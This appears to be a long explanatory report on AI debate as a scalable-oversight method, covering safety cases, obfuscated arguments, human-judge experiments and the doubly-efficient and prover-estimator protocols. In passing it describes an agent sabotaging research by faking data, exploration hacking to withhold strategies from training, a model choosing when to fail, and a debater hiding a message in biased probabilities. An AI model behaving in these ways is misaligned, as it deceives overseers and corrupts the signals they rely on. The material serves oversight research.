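UK AISI's team finds its research problems by writing out the safety case that a developer would eventually need and looking for gaps. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, on work that would take people one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and they reset the datacentre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data, so the developer has to show that it can't do enough of this to cause unacceptable harm.

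In the online version, UK AISI summarises the plan as combining debate with an answer to obfuscated arguments, good human input and exploration guarantees to produce a training signal that rewards the right behaviour. Online training would then keep the agent behaving that way after deployment, well enough for settings where a few mistakes do little damage.

The protocol needs a proof, but it isn't obvious what to prove, because nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues compare them with the answers of an imaginary procedure called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge to decide every line of the debate. M would take far too long to run. The theorist has to prove that debate, which follows only one line, gives nearly the same answers. An obfuscated argument would defeat that proof, because M would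 expose its false step and a debate might miss it.

The developer must also argue that M is mostly right, and Buhl and colleagues see several ways it could be wrong. Some truths may have no step-by-step defence, such as a researcher's sense of which project will work. A debater could also exploit an ambiguous term, as in the iceberg debate, because judges who each see one small question would not notice the change of meaning. Judges also make mistakes, and although random ones should average out over training, shared biases would not. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring judges' errors in trial debates on questions with known answers, such as in mathematics, but admit that good results there might not carry over to other subjects.

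Exploration guarantees are meant to address exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn high reward so that training never reinforces it. A debater might never use a strong counterargument that it didn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to stop training one debater, Alice, and continue training the other, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

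With online training, debate continues after the agent starts work. Every action goes through a debate, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the results. The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained for the purpose debates the paper several times. People use the paper only if it passes every time.

The developer doesn't have to show that the agent never errs. Suppose, for illustration, that training holds bad actions to 1% and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run. It then takes ten bad actions per run on average, so the company looks safe if sabotage requires 50. But an agent that took 50 bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average. UK AISI recognises this danger in its agenda. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose when to fail.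 Buhl and colleagues rely on the sealed datacentre and the resets to limit what the agent can coordinate. They say that the sketch does not work for high-stakes uses, where a few errors can do serious harm.

### A guarantee with conditions

This kind of argument rests on what the team calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process will meet some specification, up to a small error rate, given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, presents it as a middle ground between relying on tests alone, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular model behaves well on every possible input, which looks too hard. An asymptotic guarantee establishes that the system is safe if training reaches an equilibrium, so researchers also need evidence that training has reached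 one.

Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution's founders don't plan to prove them for neural networks. They hope to prove theorems under assumptions about training and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that he doesn't expect any proofs of safety, only more confidence than purely practical methods can give. The existing proofs may also need repair, since he said in the same interview that the team's 2025 paper on obfuscation had a flaw and that a revision was on its way.

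The sketch also has gaps that more theory might not fill. The newer protocols need stability, meaning small errors in the subclaims must not change the verdict. Buhl and colleagues left blank the box in their diagram for evidence that real questions are stable.

### The experiments theorists want

The same researchers ask for experiments, including some with people. UK AISI's agenda calls for trials of prover-estimator debate with human participants, tests of whether small changes to answers overturn conclusions, and comparisons of ways to have people judge subclaims. Irving regrets that research with human judges lapsed for several years after Barnes's trials. He had tried and failed to start such research at DeepMind.

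These researchers differ from others in wanting theory to come early, because it can identify what experimenters should measure. To test a supervision method, experimenters usually need tasks that some expert can grade. UK AISI warns in its agenda that tasks people can oversee easily may also be unusually easy for the method, which would hide its failures. A theory could show that the method will work on harder tasks if a certain assumption holds, and experimenters might then be able to test that assumption without superhuman tasks.

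In 2020, Barnes and Christiano preferred theory or machine-learning experiments to human trials only for the question of how to trust what a model has learned from data. That preference doesn't make them early supporters of theory over human trials in general.

In 2026 AI systems settled long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which probably makes the theorists' plan easier to carry out, though some parts more than others. This is an inference based on Bowkis and colleagues' distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a result implies. Whether the estimator really needs exponential time is a crisp question, and an AI system may now be able to answer it given some computing time. Resolution is counting on this kind of progress and has a $160 million grant to pursue it. Choosing the right mathematical model of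 a judge is a fuzzy task. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves limits on what debate can settle, but they apply only when theorists treat human judgement as a black box, and it is still open whether another model would allow better protocols. AI systems could work out what follows from many such models, but a proof can't show which of them describes real people.

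## The case that debate lacks evidence about human judges

Theorists can prove what follows from a model of the judge, but testing whether the model is right requires observing real judges. Irving and Askell (2019) argued for human studies on this basis in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Debaters win by convincing a person, so whether honesty wins depends partly on facts about people. If people are poor judges, a better training algorithm will only produce debaters who are better at fooling them.

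### Judges as amplifiers

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. Some judges will drop a bias once someone points it out, so an honest debater can lead them to a better verdict than they would reach alone. Other judges welcome any statement that confirms their bias and resist evidence against it. With these judges, the debater who appeals to the bias wins, and training reinforces that strategy.

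This suggests that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it. Irving and Askell call this an intuition, and say the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They didn't know whether people are above it. If the threshold is real and people are close to it, a modest improvement in judging could matter more than a large improvement in the rules.

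Forecasting offers a precedent for improving this kind of judgement. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professional forecasters and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in a similar way. Experimenters can measure skill at judging only on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions without known answers, so they would have to learn whether the skill carries over from one subject to another.

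Using more judges helps only if they are right more than half the time. If 101 independent judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right 45% of the time, that falls to about 16%.

### People in place of models

In 2019, language models couldn't hold a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Debate is easier to act out this way than iterated amplification. Barnes told Filan on AXRP in 2021 that acting out an amplification tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, each ignorant of the wider context, while a debate takes three.

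Experimenters have to establish whether the winning strategy is honest, which is harder than finding out whether honest debaters usually win. Debaters picked at random might lose when they lie only because they have never practised. Experimenters therefore have to train the debaters before testing the judges, and may have to retrain the debaters for each new task.

Good tasks are also hard to find. The experimenter must know an answer that the judge doesn't. The false answer has to sound plausible, the judge needs some facts to check, and the full argument has to be too long to write out. The honest player must not win just because the liar has a "tell", such as a change in tone of voice. For example, in the game about the photograph of a cat or dog, the judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. A human liar would probably stumble, but that is weak evidence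 about an AI system that can invent details instantly.

Irving and Askell describe two informal debates between experts at OpenAI. In the first, about whether two complexity classes are equal, even the layperson who sat through the debate believed the liar, having misunderstood the question without the honest debater ever finding out. In the second, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed that quantum computers have a fast method for finding inputs that make a logical circuit output "true", and the honest debater pressed for details until the liar committed to a specific step. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest one used it to show that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, which they no longer did after the liar's step. Every judge sided with the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript.

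Two debates provide almost no evidence about reliability, and Irving and Askell did not present them as data. The debates did expose a weakness in the 2018 rules, which kept the judge silent until the end. Irving said on AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that this was "just not the right thing to do". He expected trained debaters to start asking for the judge's opinion partway through, since a debater who learns early that she is losing can change her approach.

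### What human play added to the theory

Irving had hired Barnes at OpenAI to run the larger trials, whose history is one of the better arguments for human studies. Theorists already knew that perfect play could be intractable, but only the human debates suggested that a liar could often cause this on purpose, even in simple physics. Barnes and Christiano concede that their complaint that debate can reach only the complexity class MA may sound academic, but they believe this limit caused serious trouble in the human debates.

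The trials did not establish how common the problem is. In a 2025 discussion, Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe for obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim. The honest debaters may also have used poor tactics by relying too little on independent lines of evidence. If so, obfuscation might be rare in practice. Better trials might settle whether it is, but more proofs would not.

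### A few deep debates or many shallow ones

In June 2025, Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, an AI Alignment Forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) about their new protocol against obfuscation. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, partly because of doubts about the stability the protocol requires. Barnes wanted more empirical work on making debate succeed in practice and was "a bit less excited about pure theory work", though a mixture of the two could help.

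Irving, who co-wrote the proof, agreed. He thought later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation, and that too little empirical work had gone into the details as a result. He wanted more experiments with human participants, and datasets built to bring out obfuscated arguments.

Barnes then proposed that such experiments use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and test whether the judges get the right answer "with very high reliability". Experimenters more often test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Barnes objected that this takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that he had made a similar point to Pfau a few weeks earlier, when he said the high standard was what set Barnes's trials apart from some later ones.

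Rough arithmetic supports Barnes. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time after hearing a consultant and 80% of the time after a debate. A simple experiment would need about 290 verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At an hour per verdict, judging would take nearly 600 hours. Ten-minute debates would reduce the total to about 100 hours, but they might end before anyone had built an argument long enough to hide an error in.

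An average can also hide the strategy that matters most. Suppose one dishonest debater in twenty discovers how to obfuscate and always wins, while the other nineteen always lose. The judges are right 95% of the time, which looks like a success. But training rewards whatever wins, so every dishonest debater might soon be obfuscating. A researcher would learn more from spending a day on the one debate the judges got wrong than from reporting the average.

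Barnes's standard is also hard to meet because it requires many debates. A small, careful trial can show that a protocol fails, but not that it is highly reliable. If judges decide all 30 deep debates in a trial correctly, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 debates without a mistake.

Pfau took a different view in the same thread, expecting language models to apply what they learn on checkable questions reasonably well to less clear-cut ones. On this view, the value of debate depends on how much effort it takes to make them more reliable at this. One of Pfau's suggestions was to have debaters argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when they can see the proof and the judge can't. The dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one can't win by finding an error and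 has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. This is closer to the judgement involved in research advice, such as which experiment to run next.

### Human judgement throughout training

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), extend the argument beyond debate. Irving and Buhl are among the co-authors. Developers rely on human judgement when they select training data, collect preferences, audit AI systems and oversee them at work, yet researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social side of these judgements. Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks:

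- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different values and dispute them.
- People have limited attention and can review only so much.
- People have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- People can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

Debate could help most when judges lack attention or expertise, though obfuscated arguments would make lack of expertise a problem again. It is less useful when values conflict, because two careful judges may read the same honest debate and still prefer different answers.

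Psychologists already know a lot about the first bottleneck. Adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, a number people have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. But *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a workshop to recruit cognitive scientists, says that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text. A debater trained on human verdicts could learn to exploit these effects without anyone intending it.

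UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, proposes experiments on these concerns. AISI asks whether training improves when developers give more weight to verdicts that judges feel confident about, or let judges talk before they decide. Spending more time on each verdict may make judges more accurate, but leaves fewer verdicts to train on. Laypeople can sometimes tell from an expert's tone or crispness whether to trust them, and AISI asks whether AI models give similar signals. It also asks whether judges with AI assistants ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

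AISI describes all this as mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good results from imperfect participants, so it overlaps with the work on protocols. In the problems it poses, AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle know. This assumption lets experimenters score the judges, but it leaves out the disputes over values that Voudouris and colleagues count as a bottleneck.

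Researchers who judge AI-written safety research will have biases too. In the 2025 thread, Irving noted that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for such research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If the judges share that optimism, they will still approve bad schemes even when debate reflects their judgement perfectly. Bowkis and colleagues likewise expect research on hard-to-supervise questions to contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even when humans do all the research.

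### Debaters stronger than any person

On AXRP, Filan told Barnes that if people can break a debate protocol, AI systems surely can too, but asked what anyone learns if people try and fail. Barnes didn't think experiments could give strong assurance about powerful debaters. Irving and Askell similarly worried that a method would pass experiments and later fail.

Human debaters can make debate look safer than it is, because they may be bad at lying, play few games, and know little about how a particular judge thinks. On AXRP, Irving said he wouldn't feel safe if the only protection against a strong, malicious debater was its poor understanding of people. He wanted honesty to be the best strategy even for a debater that understood the judge well. Trials with human debaters can hardly test that. These trials can also underestimate debate, because they can only approximate cross-examination.

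The first reply to the objection is that the judges will stay the same. Irving and Askell write, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This only partly answers the objection, because a judge's accuracy also depends on who is arguing. A judge who spots a physicist's tricks may miss those of a model trained on millions of simulated verdicts.

Evidence of failure carries over from human debaters to stronger ones better than evidence of success does, since a judge whom an amateur can fool is unlikely to do well against an expert. Irving and Askell therefore thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, and so more valuable. They also hoped that a debate format that worked better with human debaters would still work better with stronger ones. That is plausible, but a format that blocks the tricks people use could still allow tricks that only machines can manage.

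Barnes's answer to Filan combines experiments with proofs. A theorist might prove that a protocol favours honesty as long as the rate at which judges make mistakes and the rate at which dishonest debaters find problems each stay within some limit. That leaves experimenters to test whether a person chooses correctly when faced with a small, carefully prepared choice. They can do this without imitating an entire superhuman debate, which makes this the most convincing of the replies. But they still have to consider that a strong debater will steer towards the choices that people get wrong.

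The original reason for using human debaters has also weakened, because models can now argue in ordinary language. The case for studying human judges doesn't depend on that reason.

### Researchers who want both

Several people in this dispute have argued for both new theory and human experiments, Irving more than anyone. He co-wrote the complexity results of 2018, the appeal to social scientists, the prover-estimator proof and the 2026 paper on human judgement. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he said that alignment "needs more spherical cows", meaning highly simplified models that theorists can prove things about. He also pointed out that human biases persist even when developers automate feedback, because researchers still check samples of the data and outputs themselves. Buhl has also worked on both the safety case for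 debate and the paper on human judgement.

The rule for cross-examination came from both theory and human experiments. After human debaters began exploiting ambiguous words, Barnes considered making them write down in advance every claim they might need. This wouldn't have worked, because an opponent could always ask about something that wasn't on the list. Barnes told Christiano, who mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism for a complexity class and suggested questioning a version of the debater that hadn't seen the later exchanges. AISI now wants new human experiments to test whether cross-examination still helps, because more recent human studies have left it out.

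## Doubly-efficient debate and why recursion brings the problem back

Cross-examination is also central to a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023 to avoid assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. In their protocol, an honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They called it doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater and the judge can both do their parts efficiently.

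### One disputed step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and writes instructions for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The instructions are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, pool the results with a standard statistical model, and look for reasons the studies differ. Some steps are mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement. A person could check the whole analysis in T steps, but that is too many to repeat for every answer a model gives in training.

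The debate has three moves:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including the evidence for each decision.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those steps. If the disputed step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the steps before it. Bob can find that step by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his results with hers. The honest debater's work is therefore roughly proportional to T log T, where the log T comes from keeping track of positions in the record. The judge answers at most one question that needs human judgement, however large T is. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because she has to write down a complete record, which must contain the error.

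An obfuscated argument doesn't work here because every step is a small question that a person could answer, and both debaters can predict the answer. Bob can therefore tell whether any given step is true.

The researcher doesn't have to write the instructions. Alice can propose her own plan, justify it and carry it out, and Bob can dispute a step in any of these parts. The guarantee then assumes that Alice already has a plan, and doesn't count the work of finding one.

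A judge can sometimes manage without Bob, whose job is to find the error. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They prove that a single model is enough if the conclusion would survive a small fraction of wrong answers. For example, if more than 1% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result, the judge can rely on spot checks, on the order of 100 in one of their protocols. They also prove a similar result for cases where the black box has a special algebraic structure. When neither condition holds, the judge may still need Bob.

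### When people disagree

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. In the version of the protocol for uncertain judgements, Alice states the probability that a person would say it does. If she leaves out a study and gives a probability of 75%, Bob can dispute that figure. Human raters then judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

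If Bob doesn't object, the analysis still needs a yes-or-no answer to continue, so the debaters draw one at random. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. If the result is no more than Alice's stated probability, the answer is yes. For example, if Alice picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.85, the result is 0.47, which is below Alice's 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. As long as one debater picks at random, the result is random whatever the other picks.

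Alice could still cheat by shifting every probability slightly. If she shifts each of them by about 1/T, no reasonable sample of raters would show it, but over T steps the shifts could change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit the theorem to procedures that don't magnify small errors too much. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if replacing the true human judgements O with any other set O′ always satisfies

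|P(yes under O) − P(yes under O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

K can vary widely. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 independent judgements are all yes. If each has a 99.99% chance of being yes, the conclusion holds about 90% of the time. If that chance falls by a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.89%, the conclusion holds about 33% of the time, so K is at least 570. If the conclusion instead follows the majority of 1,000 judgements, each with a 60% chance of being yes, K is less than 8.

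The number of human judgements grows with K², so this version saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. In the example where all 1,000 judgements must be yes, K² is over 300,000, so having people check everything would take less work.

The number of judgements is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with T, but it can be huge even when K is small. With K equal to 1, raters must answer the disputed question about 20 million times under the protocol's formula, because the sample must be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Much of this comes from wide safety margins in the proof, and a less demanding version would need far fewer judgements.

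The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified a slightly modified version of this theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately on any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what real systems can do.

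### What else Alice can tell the judge

In their 2026 paper on honest debaters with hidden aims, Holland and colleagues exploit this protocol's margin of error. In one example, Alice debates whether a bridge is unsafe and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can do this partly by choosing which true evidence to present. In the mathematical version, she has a hidden yes-or-no message. At every step, she adds a small amount Δ to her honest probability if the message is yes and subtracts Δ if it is no.

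The judge doesn't see most of these probabilities but sees the answers drawn from them. A slight lean can't be seen in one answer but can become clear over many. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150 times K, Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the judge could work out the message.

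This is a slow way to send a message. When K is 1, Δ has to stay below about 0.04 percentage points, and with a lean that small, it takes on the order of six million steps to convey most of one yes-or-no answer. But a debater who can choose among many true arguments in ordinary language may have much more freedom to send messages.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as a single probability. This lets him detect a constant lean √W times smaller than before, so a window of 10,000 steps catches leans a hundred times smaller. An honest Alice still wins at least 3/5 of the time when her claim is true, but an Alice whose lean is above the new limit wins at most 1/150 of the time. The judge has to do more work, because checking the average requires sampling human answers for the whole window. The check catches only leans that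 persist in one direction, so Alice could avoid it with errors that cancel out.

### Arguments too long to write out

A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out all T steps, because the protocol avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that for software, she would need documentation explaining why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

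T may be astronomically large when a model relies on patterns learned from data. Barnes and Christiano had already expected arguments based on such patterns to be hard to defend step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) considers a case where T is about the size of a model's training dataset, while the model's learned shortcut takes only about T^(1/100) steps. A ten-step shortcut would then correspond to about 10¹⁰⁰ human steps.

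Complexity theorists commonly assume that any feasible computation can be translated into any other reasonable form with at most a polynomial increase in length. If so, every feasible computation has a version that people can judge. But that version may be impractically long, since even *n*¹⁰⁰ is a polynomial. A guarantee that the honest debater needs only T log T steps is useless if nobody can carry out T steps.

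### Recursion with a second oracle

Brown-Cohen models the gap between debaters and judges with two oracles. H represents human judgement, as before, and D represents what the debaters know, including their learned shortcuts. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question H can, and some H can't. The model also assumes that a known procedure can break any question for D into a larger number of steps that people can judge.

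This makes a recursive debate possible. Alice writes an argument of *t* steps that relies on D, and Bob picks the step he thinks is wrong. Alice expands only that step into *t* smaller ones that people can judge. Bob picks one of these, and the judge checks it. The full argument would have *t*² steps, but Alice writes only 2*t*. With *k* levels, she writes about *k* times *t* steps instead of *t*ᵏ. If *t* is 1,000 and *k* is 4, that is about 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

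The saving depends on Bob knowing which step to pick. In the 2023 protocol he always knows, because both debaters can predict the right answer to every step. In the recursive version, D's answer to every question in Alice's argument may be "I don't know". An honest Alice would admit this, but a dishonest Alice answers yes or no each time, so that exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater knows which.

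She only needs to split the problem so that the same easy answer is true of almost every part, and she can do this without knowing where the error is. In the factoring example, she says that each range of numbers contains no factor.

The same could happen in the caffeine debate. Suppose Alice defends a result pooled from 1,000 trials. Both debaters know from statistical tests on the combined data that one trial used invented data, but neither can tell which. Alice labels every trial "genuine", which is true of 999 of them. Bob has to pick one trial, and Alice expands her answer into an audit of its records, which the judge spot-checks. Unless Bob happened to pick the trial with invented data, a 1-in-1,000 chance, the judge finds nothing wrong and Alice wins.

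Bob would have to audit all 1,000 trials himself to be sure of winning. If each audit takes 1,000 steps, he would need a million steps, or *t*², which is the amount of computation that recursion was supposed to avoid.

### Why a cheaper judge doesn't help

Making the judge's task even easier would not help Bob. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits of the input and transcript a judge has to read, which it calls debate query complexity. It proves that, for an input of *n* bits, reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough to settle every problem in PSPACE/poly, and that no problem outside this class can be settled by reading so few. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the computer a polynomial-length string of advice that depends only on the length of the input.

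The proof applies the 2023 method to the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the whole computation that turns the transcript into a verdict, as a circuit of *m* logic gates with two inputs each. Bob names a gate he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. With a trillion gates, the judge reads only about 43 bits.

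The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads *b* bits one after another can reach at most 2ᵇ different positions. If the input has a million bits and all of them can matter, the judge has to read at least about 20 of them.

Like the 2018 results, these theorems assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows which gate is wrong and obfuscation can't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computation as an open problem. They also count bits read rather than human judgements, and leave open how consulting people about their values would change the total. In the caffeine example, the judge already had to look at only one trial, but Bob didn't know which one to name.

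### Planting a problem Bob can solve

In the caffeine debate, Bob knows that Alice can't tell genuine trials from invented ones, but he has no way to prove it under the rules. In 2024 Brown-Cohen proposed letting Bob test her on a related problem whose answer he secretly knows.

For factoring, Bob chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy says that a range contains no factor, and one of Bob's primes is in that range, he can prove the copy wrong. In the caffeine debate, he might invent data for a trial and ask the copy whether it is genuine.

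If the copy answers correctly, Bob has to dispute a step in Alice's original argument, since she seems able to solve problems of this kind. If it doesn't, he may move the debate to the planted problem, where he knows the answer. Bob must therefore be able to create problems with known answers that Alice can't tell from the real ones. If his invented trial looked different from the others, the copy could recognise the test and say "I don't know", while Alice continued to bluff in the real debate.

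For some problems, Bob can't plant an answer. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a string that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If the problem is to find an input that produces a string fixed in advance, Bob can't create an example with a known solution without solving the problem himself. Planting is easy if he can choose the string, because he can pick an input first and compute the string from it.

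Brown-Cohen considered limiting the method to collections where each problem appears about as often as its opposite. Bob could then pick a problem and a possible solution, check whether the solution works, and use the opposite problem if it doesn't. But the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. For example, a computer can quickly find out whether a network contains a route between two points of at most a given length, but there is no known efficient way to find out whether it contains a longer route that never visits the same point twice. The restriction would therefore require debaters to solve problems thought to be intractable.

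A reader asked why the copy of Alice couldn't answer "I don't know" every time. The reply was that doing so would count against her only if someone could show that the planted problems were about as hard as the ones in the debate. Nobody knew how to define that similarity usefully, so "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through".

The discussion also suggested that obfuscation might often be easier to handle than it is with factoring. If the task is to find the best option, Alice may offer the best one she has found while knowing that more work could find a better one. Bob can then win if he gets more computing time than she does, and the judge can test whether the answer changes with who gets the extra time. With factoring, a little extra time doesn't help Bob, because he either finds a factor or learns almost nothing. The reply to the reader's question also mentioned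 a different protocol with better properties. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the false step.

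## Prover-estimator debate and its stability condition

In the caffeine debate, Bob knew that one of the 1,000 trials used invented data but couldn't say which. In prover-estimator debate, he gives each trial a 99.9% chance of being genuine and says that exactly one is not. To gain anything, Alice has to show that one of these estimates is too high or too low, and she can't tell the trials apart any better than he can.

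Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' June 2025 paper, and they are co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026. In the debate, Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each of her claims is to be true. Alice also chooses which claim to examine next, which was Bob's task in earlier recursive debates.

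### The rounds

Alice begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with Bob's probability and pays Alice a small reward if it matches her answer. The debate then goes through a series of rounds, each about one claim for which Bob has already given a probability:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
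2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A fixed rule turns yes-or-no answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability. It can depend on the answers to the subclaims before it, so he can say that two of them will probably fail together.
4. The protocol compares these new probabilities with Bob's earlier one and pays Alice if they differ in the direction she named.
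5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person answers the remaining question, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with the answer. The question may concern evidence that only Alice can supply, such as one line of a long proof. As in cross-examination, the protocol gets that line from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate.

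If the debaters are language models, Bob can express uncertainty without a special mechanism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the model whether a claim is true, then either reading the probabilities it gives to the possible answers or sampling its answer several times.

### The scoring

Let *p* be Bob's earlier probability for the current claim. To check it against his new ones, the protocol draws a yes or no for every subclaim using his new probabilities and applies the rule. Let *v* be 1 if the result is yes and 0 if it is no. Alice's direction *a* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In round *k* she gains

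rᵏ × a × (v − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, *v* is the person's answer. The rounds count down from *d* to 0 and the reward ratio *r* is less than 1, so the stakes rise as the debate goes on. If *r* is 1/4, the last four rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

The stakes have to rise because Bob can lie for several rounds before anyone can catch him. He may give a false probability for the main claim, then matching false probabilities for its subclaims and for the claims beneath them. Alice may lose money in these rounds if Bob's later estimates move further from the truth. But a person answers the last question, so at some point Bob must either depart from his earlier estimates or contradict that person. Alice's gain in that round has to cover all her earlier losses. With stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, she can have lost at most 21/64 before a last round worth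 1. In their forum post about the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving count the rounds upwards and require each stake to be more than twice the one before, which ensures that each stake exceeds the sum of all earlier ones.

In a small example, Alice has written a pull request (a proposed change to a program) and claims that it does what the users asked for. She supports this with twelve subclaims, each that the new code behaves correctly in one situation. By the agreed rule, the main claim is true if at least ten of the subclaims are. All twelve are true, but Bob gives the main claim a 40% probability, which Alice says is too low. The main claim is split once before a person checks, with a stake of 1/4 on the split and 1 on the check.

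Suppose Bob now tells the truth and gives every subclaim a probability of 100%. His new estimates imply that the main claim is certain, so Alice gains 1/4 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.15.

Suppose instead that Bob defends his 40%. He then has to say there is a 60% chance that at least three subclaims are false. He can keep his error on each one small by saying that, in that case, exactly three are false and any three are equally likely. Each subclaim is then false with probability 0.60 × 3/12, or 15%, so he gives each one 85%. His estimates are now consistent, and on average Alice gains nothing from the split. But she can pick any subclaim and say 85% is too low. A person tests the code and finds it works, and Alice gains 1 × (1 − 0.85), which is again 0.15. Bob could also try something in between, but Alice's expected gain would never fall below 0.15.

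### Why a dishonest Alice gains nothing

Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate obfuscation with a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't easily say where they are, and the person who wrote it probably can't either. The reviewer, who plays Bob's role, can still give a low probability to each claim that a part works, based on how tangled the code looks. Alice gains only if she can tell which of his estimates are too low and which are too high.

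In the simplest case, Alice's expected gain is zero. If she picks one of the caffeine trials and says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the one case where she has picked the invented trial. Her expected gain is also zero if she says "too high". This works only if her gains and losses depend on the size of Bob's error. If the protocol gave a fixed reward for naming the right direction, Alice could call every estimate too low and almost always win.

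Real arguments won't be this uniform. Some parts of a program are more likely to have bugs than others, and Alice may have some idea which. To show that Bob can still hold his own, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a property called indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities have it if no test that Alice could carry out can tell the true answers from answers drawn at random with those probabilities. Formally, for every such test *f*,

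|E[f(true answers)] − E[f(answers drawn from Bob's probabilities)]| < δ,

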